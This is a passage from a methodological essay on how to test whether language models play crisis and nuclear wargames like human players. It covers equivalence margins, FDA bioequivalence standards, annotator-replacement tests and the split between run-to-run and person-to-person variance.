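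The players may also be more forceful than real leaders would be. League and Dawson note that games push players strongly towards action in a way that real crises do not. Panda and Reddie say that states' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and that, anecdotally, wargame data do too. If they are right, a model at the 50th percentile of wargame players might be much more escalatory than the median real decision-maker. Nobody can check this directly for nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one.

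The rank also doesn't show who decided well. League and Dawson suggest judging that by comparing models with mathematically optimal play, but this requires a game with a known best strategy, which most crisis games don't have. The International Crisis Wargame had no umpire, so its records can't show whether the nine teams that used nuclear weapons did better or worse than the other 88.

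## Testing whether a model is close enough to human players

A game designer who wants to use a model as a player has to show that it plays enough like people. An *equivalence test* can show this. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would tolerate, called the equivalence margin, and conclude that the model is close enough only if the data rule out a larger one. Ordinary significance tests can't show that the model is close enough, because they can only provide evidence that a difference exists.

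### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose 5 of 10 human teams order an air attack, and a model does so in 8 of 10 runs. The difference of 30 percentage points is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the model behaves like people, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 70 points. The model might be slightly more restrained than people, or it might order air attacks in nearly every crisis where people are split.

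If failing to find a difference counted as showing that the model is close enough to human players, researchers could get that result by collecting less data. With 100 human teams and 100 model runs at the same two rates, the difference would be highly statistically significant.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* points out that, in tests of language models generally, observing no effect does not show that two measurements agree. The same applies to the "matches" that Lamparth and colleagues counted between human teams and models.

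### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is the *two one-sided tests* procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends it for checking whether a generic drug delivers as much of its active ingredient as the original, and *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains it for psychologists. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft guidance for drug companies, sets out the steps.

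Suppose the margin is 15 percentage points, and a model orders air attacks 4 points more often than human teams do, with a standard error of 5 points. The first test assumes that the model's true rate is at least 15 points below the human rate. The observed difference is 19 points above that bound, or 3.8 standard errors. The second test assumes that the true rate is at least 15 points above the human rate, and the observed difference is 11 points below that bound, or 2.2 standard errors. Both results exceed the 1.645 standard errors required for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so the researchers can reject both assumptions and conclude that the model's rate is within 15 points of the human rate.

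A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. Here the interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 5, or about −4 to 12. The level is 90 percent instead of the usual 95 because each end of the interval corresponds to one test and leaves out 5 percent. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still no more than 5 percent, since the true difference can't be beyond both bounds of the margin at once.

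With a margin of 15 points, the interval can lead to four different conclusions:

| 90 percent interval, model minus human rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to 8 | Close enough, with no clear difference |
| 2 to 12 | Close enough, although there is a small difference |
| −6 to 24 | Inconclusive |
| 18 to 40 | Too far apart |

In the second row, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

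Small studies usually fall in the third row. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared three pairs of settings for measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, using 198 difficult questions and a margin fixed in advance. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, the interval excluded zero, so the two settings did differ, but the data could not show whether the difference was larger than the margin.

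### 48 teams and 80 games

Lamparth and colleagues had 48 human teams and 80 games for each configuration of a model. If people and the model each choose an action with probability *p*, the 90 percent interval extends on either side of the observed difference by

1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/48 + *p*(1 − *p*)/80)

For an action chosen half the time, this is 15.0 percentage points. Even if the human teams and the model chose it equally often, the interval would run from −15.0 to 15.0, and the study would narrowly fail to establish equivalence within 15 points. Any observed difference would push one end of the interval further beyond that limit.

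An observed difference of exactly zero is unlikely, even when the true difference is zero. A study of this size would need a margin of about 27 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence between two identical rates. Under that margin, a model that opens fire in 75 percent of crises would count as equivalent to teams that do so in 50 percent, which few people would accept.

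Even with unlimited model runs, the interval would still extend about 12 points either way, because there are only 48 human teams.

The absolute difference between people and the model can be estimated more precisely for rare actions. If people and the model each choose an action 10 percent of the time, the interval extends only 9 points. But the simple formula is unreliable for very rare actions, and if neither people nor the model ever choose one, the interval has zero width. The FDA warns that statisticians do not always agree on the best method for comparing two yes-or-no rates, and advises choosing one carefully. A version of Wilson's method for two groups is one reasonable choice.

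The calculation also treats the 80 games as independent, but each simulated team played eight of them, and games by the same team may resemble one another. If any two games by the same team have a correlation of *r*, the 80 games contain as much information as 80 ÷ (1 + 7*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 80 games to the equivalent of about 47 and widens the interval to 17 points on either side. A correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 18 and widens the interval to 23 points on either side.

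Showing that a model is equivalent to people on every action is even harder. If each of the 21 actions independently had an 80 percent chance of passing its own test, the chance that all 21 would pass would be less than 1 percent. It makes more sense to choose two or three important actions beforehand, such as opening fire and invading, and test those.

### Choosing the margin

Whether a model counts as close enough to human players depends on the margin, the largest difference researchers will accept. No formula can determine this margin, and researchers need to choose it before they see the results, because almost any model would count as equivalent to people if the margin were wide enough.

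The most defensible margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* calls this the smallest effect size of interest. For most drugs, the FDA requires the ratio of the two products' averages to be between 80 and 125 percent, based on a clinical judgement that it should refuse products outside those limits. A defence ministry could similarly decide to tolerate at most five extra recommendations to open fire per hundred crises, which would make the margin 5 percentage points.

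Margins small enough to matter for policy usually require large samples. For an action that humans choose half the time, a study would need more than 850 human teams to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a model is within 5 percentage points of them, even with unlimited model runs and no true difference. The International Crisis Wargame had 115 teams.

For nuclear use, a margin in percentage points can also be misleading. About 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, so with a 15-point margin, a model that used them 24 percent of the time would pass. A margin expressed as a ratio is safer, but applying the FDA's range of 80 to 125 percent to an outcome this rare would require about 1,700 teams.

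Graded escalation scores have no natural unit, so researchers could set the margin as a fraction of the human standard deviation. A study with 48 teams and many model runs could test a margin of half a standard deviation. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model at the upper edge of this margin would have an average score at the 69th percentile of human scores, which seems close enough for some purposes.

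But a margin of half a standard deviation makes the test easier the more the players disagree. For the two invented groups of ten teams, both with a mean of 20, the margin is 5.3 points for the split group and only 1.3 for the bunched one. A model with a true average of 23 would be close enough to the first group and too far from the second. That is reasonable if the aim is to fit in among the players, but not if a three-point rise in escalation has the same consequences in both groups. With only ten teams, the true standard deviation could also easily be 30 percent lower or 80 percent higher than the estimate, so it is better to take the standard deviation from an earlier study.

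A third option is to set the margin at the gap between two groups of people, on the argument that a model need not be closer to people than people are to one another. This is attractive in principle, but the margin depends on which groups are compared. Suppose researchers split 48 teams at random into two halves and compare how often each half chooses an action with a true rate of 50 percent. About 11 percent of the time, the halves will match exactly, and the resulting margin of zero will make equivalence impossible to establish. About 6 percent of the time, they will differ by at least 29 percentage points, which is far too generous a margin. The gap between random halves shrinks towards zero as the number of teams grows, so it mostly measures sample size.

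The gap is more informative when the two groups are different kinds of people whom the organisers already treat as interchangeable. If a ministry will fill seats with either serving officers or civilian analysts, a well-measured difference between the two would be a sensible margin for how far a model can differ from human players.

### Averages, populations and individuals

So far, these tests have compared averages, and a model can match the human average without playing like any human. Drug regulators faced the same problem. In *Consideration of Individual Bioequivalence*, Anderson and Hauck (1990) pointed out that two drugs can have similar average effects, yet a particular patient may respond differently to each. Switching drugs could therefore harm a patient who is doing well on one of them.

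This led to a distinction between three standards, which *New bioequivalence studies* summarises. *Average equivalence* compares only the means. *Population equivalence* also compares the total variation among patients, and is meant for a doctor choosing which product to give a new patient. *Individual equivalence* is meant for a patient who is already taking one product and may switch, so it compares each person's responses to the two.

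FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) gives a formula for each. For population equivalence, the main version is

((*μ*T − *μ*R)² + (*σ*T² − *σ*R²)) ÷ *σ*R² ≤ *θ*

T is the test product and R the reference product, *μ* is a mean, *σ*² is the total variance, and *θ* is a limit set in advance. If the reference product varies very little, a fixed constant replaces *σ*R² in the denominator to keep the standard from becoming unreasonably strict. A company has to show with 95 percent confidence that the score on the left is no higher than the limit.

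In a wargame, the model's runs are the test product and the human teams are the reference. Two identical distributions score 0. But because the model's variance enters with a plus sign, lower variance reduces the score, and a lower score is better. The table applies the formula to the invented teams that split into two clusters, whose mean is 20 and standard deviation 10.6. (FDA uses logarithms of drug measurements. Escalation scores can be zero or negative, so the table uses the scores themselves.)

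| Model's mean | Model's standard deviation | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 30 | 1 | −0.11 |

The model that always scores close to 20 does much better than one with exactly the human mean and spread, even though no team scored near 20. Even the model that always scores close to 30 does slightly better than the model that matches the humans, because its low variance more than offsets an average 10 points too high.

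The FDA derives the formula from the expected squared difference between a patient on the new product and another on the old, divided by the expected squared difference between two patients on the old product. A new product that works more consistently lowers this ratio, which is reasonable for drugs. In a wargame, however, a model's run can be closer to a typical team's score than a second human team's would be, simply because the model stays near the middle of the human scores.

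The FDA also requires the estimated ratio of averages to fall between 80 and 125 percent. The model at 30 fails because its average is 150 percent of the human one, but the model at 20 passes. A designer who wants the variety of a human group should therefore test the spread separately, with both a lower and an upper limit. If the limits for the ratio of standard deviations were also 80 and 125 percent, a study would need about 87 human teams to have an 80 percent chance of success. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve, runs are unlimited and there is no true difference.

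Matching both the mean and the standard deviation still would not reproduce the two clusters. The FDA's 2022 draft addresses a similar problem with drug particles, whose size distribution can have several peaks. It describes a comparison based on *earth mover's distance*, the same idea Saxena and colleagues used to measure how far models' answers would have to move to match people's.

Individual equivalence requires much more data. Its formula replaces total variance with the variance within one person, and adds a term for how much the gap between the two products varies from person to person. FDA calculates that even when the averages are identical, if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1356 on the logarithmic scale, about 10 percent of people will have a personal ratio outside 80 to 125 percent. Estimating this variation requires patients to take each product more than once.

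The nearest equivalent in wargaming would be a model meant to stand in for a particular official. The official and the model would each have to play the same crisis at least twice, and researchers would have to repeat this with many officials, each with their own version of the model. The human series described earlier lack these repeat plays. A general-purpose model is unlikely to pass such a test anyway. For example, in the split group, replacing any team with the model that always scores close to 20 would change that team's score by about eight points or more.

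Regulators make little use of individual equivalence either. FDA's 2022 draft guidance says the agency does not currently use it and applies population equivalence mainly to certain laboratory studies. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026 and still covers population equivalence for laboratory studies.

### One more member of the group

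Researchers who use models to label texts take a different approach. They often have several people judge the same texts, for example on whether a post is abusive, and test whether a model could replace one of them by measuring how well its answers fit with the group's. In a wargame, the players would correspond to the people labelling texts, and the decisions they face would correspond to the texts.

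Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare a model with people by leaving out one person at a time. Suppose five players face the same decisions. Researchers set aside the first player and count, for each decision, how many of the other four agreed with that player and how many agreed with the model. They then calculate the share of decisions on which the model matched at least as many of the other four as the player did, and the share on which the player matched at least as many as the model did, so ties count towards both.

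The model beats that player if its share, plus a small allowance for the lower cost of using a model, is significantly higher than the player's share. Researchers repeat this for every player, correct for the number of tests, and pass the model if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

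This is a *non-inferiority test*. The model may match the other players' choices better than a person does, but not worse by more than the allowance. Suppose each decision has two options, and each player independently picks the more popular one 70 percent of the time. A model that always picks the popular option will fit the other four players at least as well as the missing player does on 97 percent of decisions, while the missing player will fit them at least as well as the model does on 80 percent. With 100 decisions the model would pass easily, even though no player would come close to choosing the popular option every time.

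A one-sided test, or non-inferiority test, suits some purposes. An official might only want to know that a model is not much more willing to use force than people are, and would welcome a model that is less willing. The FDA does something similar with generic opioids designed to deter abuse, which must be no easier to abuse than the original. But a one-sided test can't support the claim that a model plays like a person.

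### The statistical Turing test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test whether replacing a person with a model makes a group's agreement much higher or lower. They measure agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They replace each person in turn with the model and average the agreement of the mixed groups. The model passes if two one-sided tests show that this average is within a margin of the all-human group's agreement. The margin is a fraction of the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people.

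He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini this way on two datasets. For movie ratings, agreement was 0.199 both with and without the model, and the model passed. For judgements of whether political statements were true, agreement was 0.098 among people alone and 0.100 with the model included, and the model failed.

He and colleagues attribute the failure to the greater difficulty of checking facts. That may be so, but failing an equivalence test is not evidence of a difference, and these two figures are almost identical. As a check, they also replaced people's answers with random ones. On the political statements this lowered agreement only to 0.090, and the random answers came closer to passing than the model did (a *p*-value of 0.092 against 0.155, where 0.05 or less is a pass). Each group had 43 people, so replacing one of them hardly changed the agreement, regardless of the replacement. The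 margin was also very unstable, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repetitions.

The method has a more basic flaw in how it estimates uncertainty. He and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, in which a computer draws many new samples from the existing data, repeating some items and leaving out others, but their formula treats each of these samples as a new observation. On the movie ratings, the *p*-values tended to fall as they increased the number of samples, which they interpret as greater stability. A researcher could therefore make a result more significant just by drawing more bootstrap samples, without collecting any new data. Taking an interval directly from the spread of the bootstrap results would be safer.

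### AltRA-Test

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does take the result directly from the bootstrap. Unlike both earlier methods, its test does not require the same people to answer every item, a requirement that 11 of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet.

The computer draws a random sample of items and, for each item, three of the human answers. It calculates the agreement among these answers, then replaces one answer per item with the model's and recalculates it. The computer repeats this process 300 times, and the model passes if the loss of agreement was smaller than the margin in at least about 95 percent of the repetitions.

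The default margin is 10 percent of human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the model passes if the test shows that agreement within a group that includes it is above 0.56. In simulations with 100 items, a model that made fewer errors than people passed 88 percent of the time, and one that made more errors passed less than 5 percent of the time.

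When Omar and colleagues prompted 18 models in one standard way, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. For labelling texts, this suggests the model is better than another recruit at finding the answer people share, but in a wargame it could equally mean the model is too conventional. For researchers who want to preserve disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of the test, which also fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

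In their simulations, when people fall into two camps, a model that follows the larger camp usually passes, and one that follows the smaller camp rarely does if the larger camp dominates. In the International Crisis Wargame, a model that played just like the 37 percent of teams that invaded the neighbour could therefore fail. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each camp separately when its members can be identified beforehand, for example by nationality or profession.

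### What a wargame version needs

The main obstacle is that these tests compare answers across many items, and wargames produce few decisions. Lamparth and colleagues' game has 21 yes-or-no choices, but they come from only two moves and tend to occur together, so for this purpose they are closer to two decisions than to 21.

Longer games don't solve the problem if they branch. In Payne's tournament, each turn depended on what both sides had done before, so two players would rarely face the same decision after the first turn. The decisions have to be fixed in advance, as they were in the International Crisis Wargame. But its two rounds took about three hours, so 50 decisions at that pace would take about 75 hours.

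Short written scenarios with a menu of responses, like those Jensen and colleagues gave to models, would be more practical because a player could answer dozens of them in a day. But they measure quick individual judgements rather than what a team decides after arguing about a crisis, and a model that passes a test of one might not pass a test of the other.

AltRA-Test is a compromise that lets different teams make different decisions, as long as each decision has at least three human answers. Thirty teams could provide the 300 answers needed for a hundred decisions by making ten decisions each.

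The test also requires some agreement among the human players. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend at least 0.2. Low agreement may not be a serious problem for wargames. The published rates for the five violent actions in the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame imply an agreement of about 0.40, largely because most teams ordered special forces operations and few used nuclear weapons. Agreement would be lower in a study limited to choices that divide players.

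Even with ideal data, measures of agreement can miss a model's bias towards force, which is what matters most in a wargame. Suppose players face a hundred decisions between force and restraint. The majority favours force in half of them and restraint in the other half, and each player departs from the majority 20 percent of the time, equally often in each direction. A model also departs from the majority in 20 of the hundred decisions, but always towards force. It agrees with any given player as often as another player would. Replacing one of three players with the model lowers Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.36 to 0.35, well within AltRA-Test's margin of 0.064. Yet the model chooses force in 70 decisions, while people choose it in 50. A study that used one of these tests would therefore also need an equivalence test on the average escalation score.

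## Variation between runs and variation between people

Researchers often find that many runs of one model are much more alike than plays by many different people. This alone doesn't show that the model plays unlike a person. People's plays vary because the players have different temperaments and opinions, and because each player might choose differently on another day. When one model makes every run, the first source of variation is missing.

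### Splitting the variance

Imagine that each player could play the same crisis again and again, with no memory of earlier plays. The player's scores would settle around a long-run average, and any single score would have three parts:

score = mean of all players + this player's difference from that mean + chance variation in this play

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, use the same equation for survey answers from a language model that imitates particular people. If the chance variation is unrelated to who is playing, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

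variance of single human plays = person-to-person variance + run-to-run variance

In repeated runs of one model, the player's difference from the mean is the same every time, so it adds nothing to the spread:

variance of one model's runs = that model's run-to-run variance

Comparing these two variances therefore sets two kinds of human variation against one kind of model variation.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the human variance that comes from differences between people:

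intraclass correlation = person-to-person variance ÷ (person-to-person variance + run-to-run variance)

It is 1 if each player always gets the same score and 0 if players differ only by chance. It also equals the expected correlation between two plays by the same players, so researchers can estimate it by having each player play twice.

### One model among steady players

Suppose players' long-run averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and each player's own plays vary around that player's average with a standard deviation of 8. Single plays by different people then have a variance of 20² + 8² = 464, or a standard deviation of 21.5. A model's runs have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25.

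The model's average is 12 points above the human mean, or 0.6 standard deviations of the players' averages. That puts it at about the 73rd percentile, so more than a quarter of players are more forceful than the model.

The same model looks very strange in a comparison of variances. The variance across single human plays is 18.6 times the variance across the model's runs. With 48 human plays and 20 model runs, any ratio above about 2.3 would be statistically significant.

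But suppose a person takes the model's place and plays the crisis twenty times. This player's variance is 8² = 64, and the ratio 464 ÷ 64 = 7.25 is also far above 2.3. Almost every player in this population would fail the test, including one whose average is exactly 50.

The fair comparison is between the model's standard deviation of 5 and one person's 8:

| Comparison | Variances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
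| Different people's single plays and the model's runs | 464 and 25 | 18.6 |
| Different people's single plays and one person's replays | 464 and 64 | 7.25 |
| One person's replays and the model's runs | 64 and 25 | 2.56 |

The ratio of 18.6 is the product of the other two ratios. Most of it comes from people differing from one another, and only a factor of 2.56 comes from the model being steadier than a person. With twenty runs by the model and twenty replays by one person, a test would detect that modest difference only about half the time. Real players would also differ in how steady they are, so some might vary as little as the model.

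### Where the argument from low variation fails

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's runs vary less than single plays by different people.
2. Single plays by different people show how much one person varies from play to play.
3. A player that varies much less from play to play than one person does is not playing like a person.
4. Therefore, the model does not play like a person.

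Premise 1 is easy to check and often true. Premise 2 is false whenever players have different long-run averages, and the argument depends on it because nothing else connects the spread of a group to the behaviour of one person. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, however large the ratio in premise 1 is.

Premise 3 is more plausible but still debatable. An official who follows a settled doctrine might give the same advice every time, and we would still say the official was playing like a person.

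Researchers could repair the argument by replacing premise 2 with a measurement. They would have people replay the crisis, measure how much each person varies from one replay to the next, and compare that with the model's variation between runs. Premise 1 alone supports a different conclusion, that a set of the model's runs does not resemble a group of people.

Brousse and Radpour (2026) show in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* how easily the two conclusions are confused. They asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake", with "even" or "only" added. The model answered each prompt twenty times and gave the "only" sentences the top rating of 5 in all 2,400 answers. People's ratings of those sentences averaged 4.31.

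Brousse and Radpour explain that variation across a model's runs is noise around a single judgement, while variation across people reflects real differences in interpretation. Yet they also treat the model's lack of variability as a reason to doubt that language models represent human cognition well. That doubt may be right for human cognition in general, but a single person who understood "only" as the model did might also answer 5 every time.

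Brousse and Radpour's data could support a fairer test. The model gave a 5 to all thirty "only" sentences, and each person's ratings across different sentences would show how many people did the same. They don't report that number.

### Tests of whole distributions

Comparing whole distributions instead of variances doesn't solve the problem. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, a common way to compare two sets of scores, finds the share of each set at or below each possible score. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any score.

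In the example, the largest gap is 0.52. It occurs at a score of about 53, with 56 percent of single human plays but only 4 percent of the model's runs at or below that score. With 100 plays on each side, any gap above about 0.19 is significant, so the model fails the test.

A person with the same average as the model and a standard deviation of 8 would have a gap of 0.43 and fail too. Even the most typical player in the population, whose average is exactly 50, would have a gap of about 0.22 and so would tend to fail.

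The test would also accept a very atypical model. Suppose another model's runs have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 21.5, the same as single plays by different people. This model would pass, although its variance is 7.25 times that of any one person. It might seek a settlement in one run and order an invasion in the next, though no person in the population varies that much.

Earth mover's distance has the same problem. If the player who averages 50 replayed the crisis many times, their scores would have to move by about 11 points on average to match the group's. Saxena and colleagues compared fifty runs of each language model with a human population, so one person playing fifty times would also have shown some of the distance they found.

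These tests do suit a researcher who wants to reproduce a population. Suchecki and Florès describe a method of simulating consumers that other researchers checked against 57 surveys of personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated answers had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov similarity to the real ones above 0.85. A company testing a new toothpaste wants to know the range of reactions among its customers, so the spread across people is the right standard.

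### What one play per team leaves open

The split matters even more for yes-or-no outcomes. In the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 of 97 teams used nuclear weapons. Every team may have had a 9 percent chance of doing so, or 9 percent of teams may be ones that would use nuclear weapons every time while the rest never would. Either way, about nine of 97 teams would use them in a single play.

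Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in 30 percent of its runs. If every team has a 9 percent chance of using them, the model's rate is higher than every team's. If 9 percent of teams always use them and the others never do, the model is at the 91st percentile.

No analysis of single plays can tell these possibilities apart, because a yes-or-no outcome with an overall rate of 9 percent always has a variance of 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.08. That variance is entirely between runs if every team has the same chance of the outcome, and entirely between people if each team always does the same thing.

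*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that *t* yes-or-no results for each individual give information only about the first *t* *moments* of the individuals' underlying rates (the average rate, the average squared rate, and so on). If each team plays only once, the data therefore give information only about the average rate.

The average limits where the model can fall among the teams. If more than 30 percent of teams had a rate of at least 30 percent, the model's rate, the overall rate would be above 9 percent. At least 70 percent of teams must therefore have a lower rate than the model, which puts it between the 70th and 100th percentiles. But the overall rate is uncertain, and if it were 17 percent, the top of its confidence interval, the model could be as low as the 43rd percentile.

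A second play by each team would help a great deal. These are the results to expect if all 97 teams played the same crisis twice:

| Teams' underlying rates | Nuclear use in both plays | In one play | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every team has the same 9 percent chance | 1 | 16 | 80 |
| 9 percent of teams always, the rest never | 9 | 0 | 88 |

Tian and colleagues illustrate the same idea with coins. If someone flips a large number of coins twice each, and heads-heads, tails-tails, heads-tails and tails-heads each come up a quarter of the time, nearly all the coins must be fair. A mixture of coins, some biased towards heads and others towards tails, would produce more matching pairs.

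Two plays each are still too few to determine the distribution of rates, because many different sets of rates have the same average and the same average square. Tian and colleagues prove that with *t* plays each, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4*t*) in the distribution, measured by earth mover's distance, however many individuals take part. That limit is 12.5 percentage points for two plays and 2.5 for ten.

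The real teams were not all equally likely to use nuclear weapons, since only teams with the cyber weapon used them. But that difference is between teams with different briefings, and how much teams with the same briefing differ remains unknown.

### Why more runs of the model don't help

In the example, the standard error of the model's average is 1.1 points after 20 runs and 0.16 after 1,000. Every run includes the model's 12-point difference from the human mean, so averaging more runs doesn't remove it. Individual people differ from the human mean in different directions, so their differences partly cancel when researchers average their plays.

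League and Dawson's example of a butcher's thumb on the scale illustrates the same point, but imperfectly, because a crisis has no correct escalation score that corresponds to a steak's true weight. Observers would attribute a 12-point lean in a human player to temperament. Records of human play can show how common such a lean is, but not whether it is a mistake.

League and Dawson also suggest running sets of games with different model versions, vendors and prompts. That would show how much models differ from one another, but only a comparison with people would reveal a bias shared by all the models.

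To choose the number of runs, Lin suggests deciding in advance how narrow the confidence interval for the average should be, then running the model until the interval is that narrow. In the example, about 100 runs would estimate the model's average to within one point. With 48 people playing once each, the human average would still be known only to within about six points, so after that it would be better to recruit more people than to run the model more.

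### How consistent are people?

No public wargame data appear to show the same people replaying the same crisis. The nearest evidence is the link that Lamparth and colleagues found between a team's first move and its second. The table gives the share of second moves that were aggressive, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Gap in points |
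|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% (86–100) | 65% (50–78) | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% (94–100) | 85% (76–93) | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 99% (96–100) | 73% (63–83) | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% (78–94) | 14 |

GPT-4 has almost the same gap as the human teams, even though one model made all of its runs. The simulated teams had different members, but changing how the members were described did not significantly affect their choices. A gap of this size can therefore arise within a single play without some teams being lastingly more hawkish than others, probably because the second discussion follows on from the first. Human teams also made both moves in one session and could remember what they had just argued. The table shows that teams are fairly consistent within a game, but not how they would play it on another day.

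Evidence on how much one person's choices vary between plays has to come from other kinds of decision. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), Americans played five economic games for real money, including sharing money with another player and contributing to a common fund, and played them again two weeks later. In a group of 200 participants, people made the same choice 53 percent of the time, while simulations of them by Claude Opus 5.5 did so 87 to 89 percent of the time when run twice. Across all participants, the correlation between the two occasions averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.31 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.50 for the amount sent in a trust game. If wargames were similar, less than half of the variance in single plays would come from lasting differences between people.

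Choices about risk seem even less consistent. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Reliability, the share of variation that is not random error, was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks but only 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks.

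*Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a true replay. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, 275 people made the same sixteen trust decisions without seeing how the partner responded to each decision. Their trust in the game was unstable from session to session, but their questionnaire answers about trusting others were substantially stable.

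By contrast, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, concludes that cooperative behaviour is stable across settings and over time. The findings may conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.44 means that people who cooperate more on one occasion clearly tend to do so on another, though more than half of the variation has other causes.

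These figures matter for the example, which assumed that 86 percent of the variance came from differences between people. The table keeps the total variance at 464 and the model's mean at 62, and changes only the split:

| Share of variance between people | Standard deviation of players' averages | Standard deviation of one player's plays | Model's percentile among players' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
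| 86% (the example) | 20.0 | 8.0 | 73 |
| 44% (as in the economic games) | 14.3 | 16.1 | 80 |
| 25% (as in the risk tasks) | 10.8 | 18.7 | 87 |

If people are less consistent, their long-run averages must be closer together, and the model's average becomes more unusual. Ranking that average among single human plays would give the 71st percentile in all three cases. It is safer to rank a single run among single plays, and to rank the model's average only when people have replayed the game enough times to estimate their averages.

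The model's low variation also becomes more unusual, because its standard deviation of 5 is not far from 8 but is much smaller than 18.7. In that case the repaired argument's premise about individuals would be true, since the model would vary far less than a person does. Low variation may therefore be a real difference between models and people, but data with only one play per person can't establish it.

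The same uncertainty affects a figure from Suchecki and Florès. They gave GPT-5-mini detailed profiles of real survey respondents, and its run-to-run variance was only 12 percent of the human variance that the profiles left unexplained. But each person answered only once, so the human figure combines lasting differences between people with chance variation in each person's answers. If 30 percent of the total variance in people's answers came from the same person answering differently on different occasions, the model's run-to-run variance would be about a third of a person's. Suchecki and Florès are still right that repeated runs are no substitute for sampling different people.

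### What a replay study would need

Nobody knows whether crisis decisions are as unstable as choices about small sums of money. Three hours of briefing and discussion might make people more consistent, and so might professional training. But League and Dawson note that players' physical and psychological states vary from day to day. Playing in teams would not necessarily reduce the share of variance that comes from this instability. If a team simply averaged the choices of five members whose moods varied independently, the variance between teams and the variance between one team's repeated plays would both be a fifth of what they are for individuals, so their ratio would stay the same.

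Averaging over many decisions makes a measure more reliable. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general risk-preference score based on 39 measures. Its test-retest reliability over six months was 0.85, higher than that of single behavioural tasks. We can estimate how many plays a wargame would need to match this from the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha, with *k* as the number of plays and *r* as the correlation between them. Each team would need about seven plays if *r* is 0.44, and about seventeen if it is 0.25.

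Estimating how much a typical team varies from run to run takes far fewer games than placing each team accurately. If forty teams each played the same crisis twice, their results would give the run-to-run standard deviation to within about 20 percent.

The main difficulty is memory, because people who remember their first plan may repeat it to seem consistent or change it out of curiosity. A model that starts each run afresh has no record of earlier runs and is given exactly the same wording each time. Lin notes that its answers vary because of random sampling, small computing differences and unannounced updates, not mood or fatigue. A person returning after a month may read the same briefing with different things in mind, so it might be fairer to also reword the model's briefing between runs without changing its meaning.

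## How much models vary and when low variation matters

The steady model in the last example was invented, and real models are often less steady. Many change their answer when researchers ask the same question about a nuclear crisis several times. Yet in surveys and economic experiments, model answers usually vary less than human answers. Whether this low variation is a problem depends on what the model is used for.

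### The same prompt five times

Jensen and colleagues measured how much models' answers to nuclear questions vary from run to run. Two international relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios in their benchmark, 76 of them about escalation. The benchmark expands these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advises and adding sentences that raise the stakes. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

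A model's five answers to the same prompt all matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, at 72 percent. If the models chose their most likely option with the same probability on every prompt, that probability would have to be about 84 percent to produce the 43 percent figure, and at least four of the five answers would match on 83 percent of prompts. The actual figure is 67 percent, and differences between the eight models explain little of the gap. The models must therefore choose the same option almost every time on some prompts and vary widely on others.

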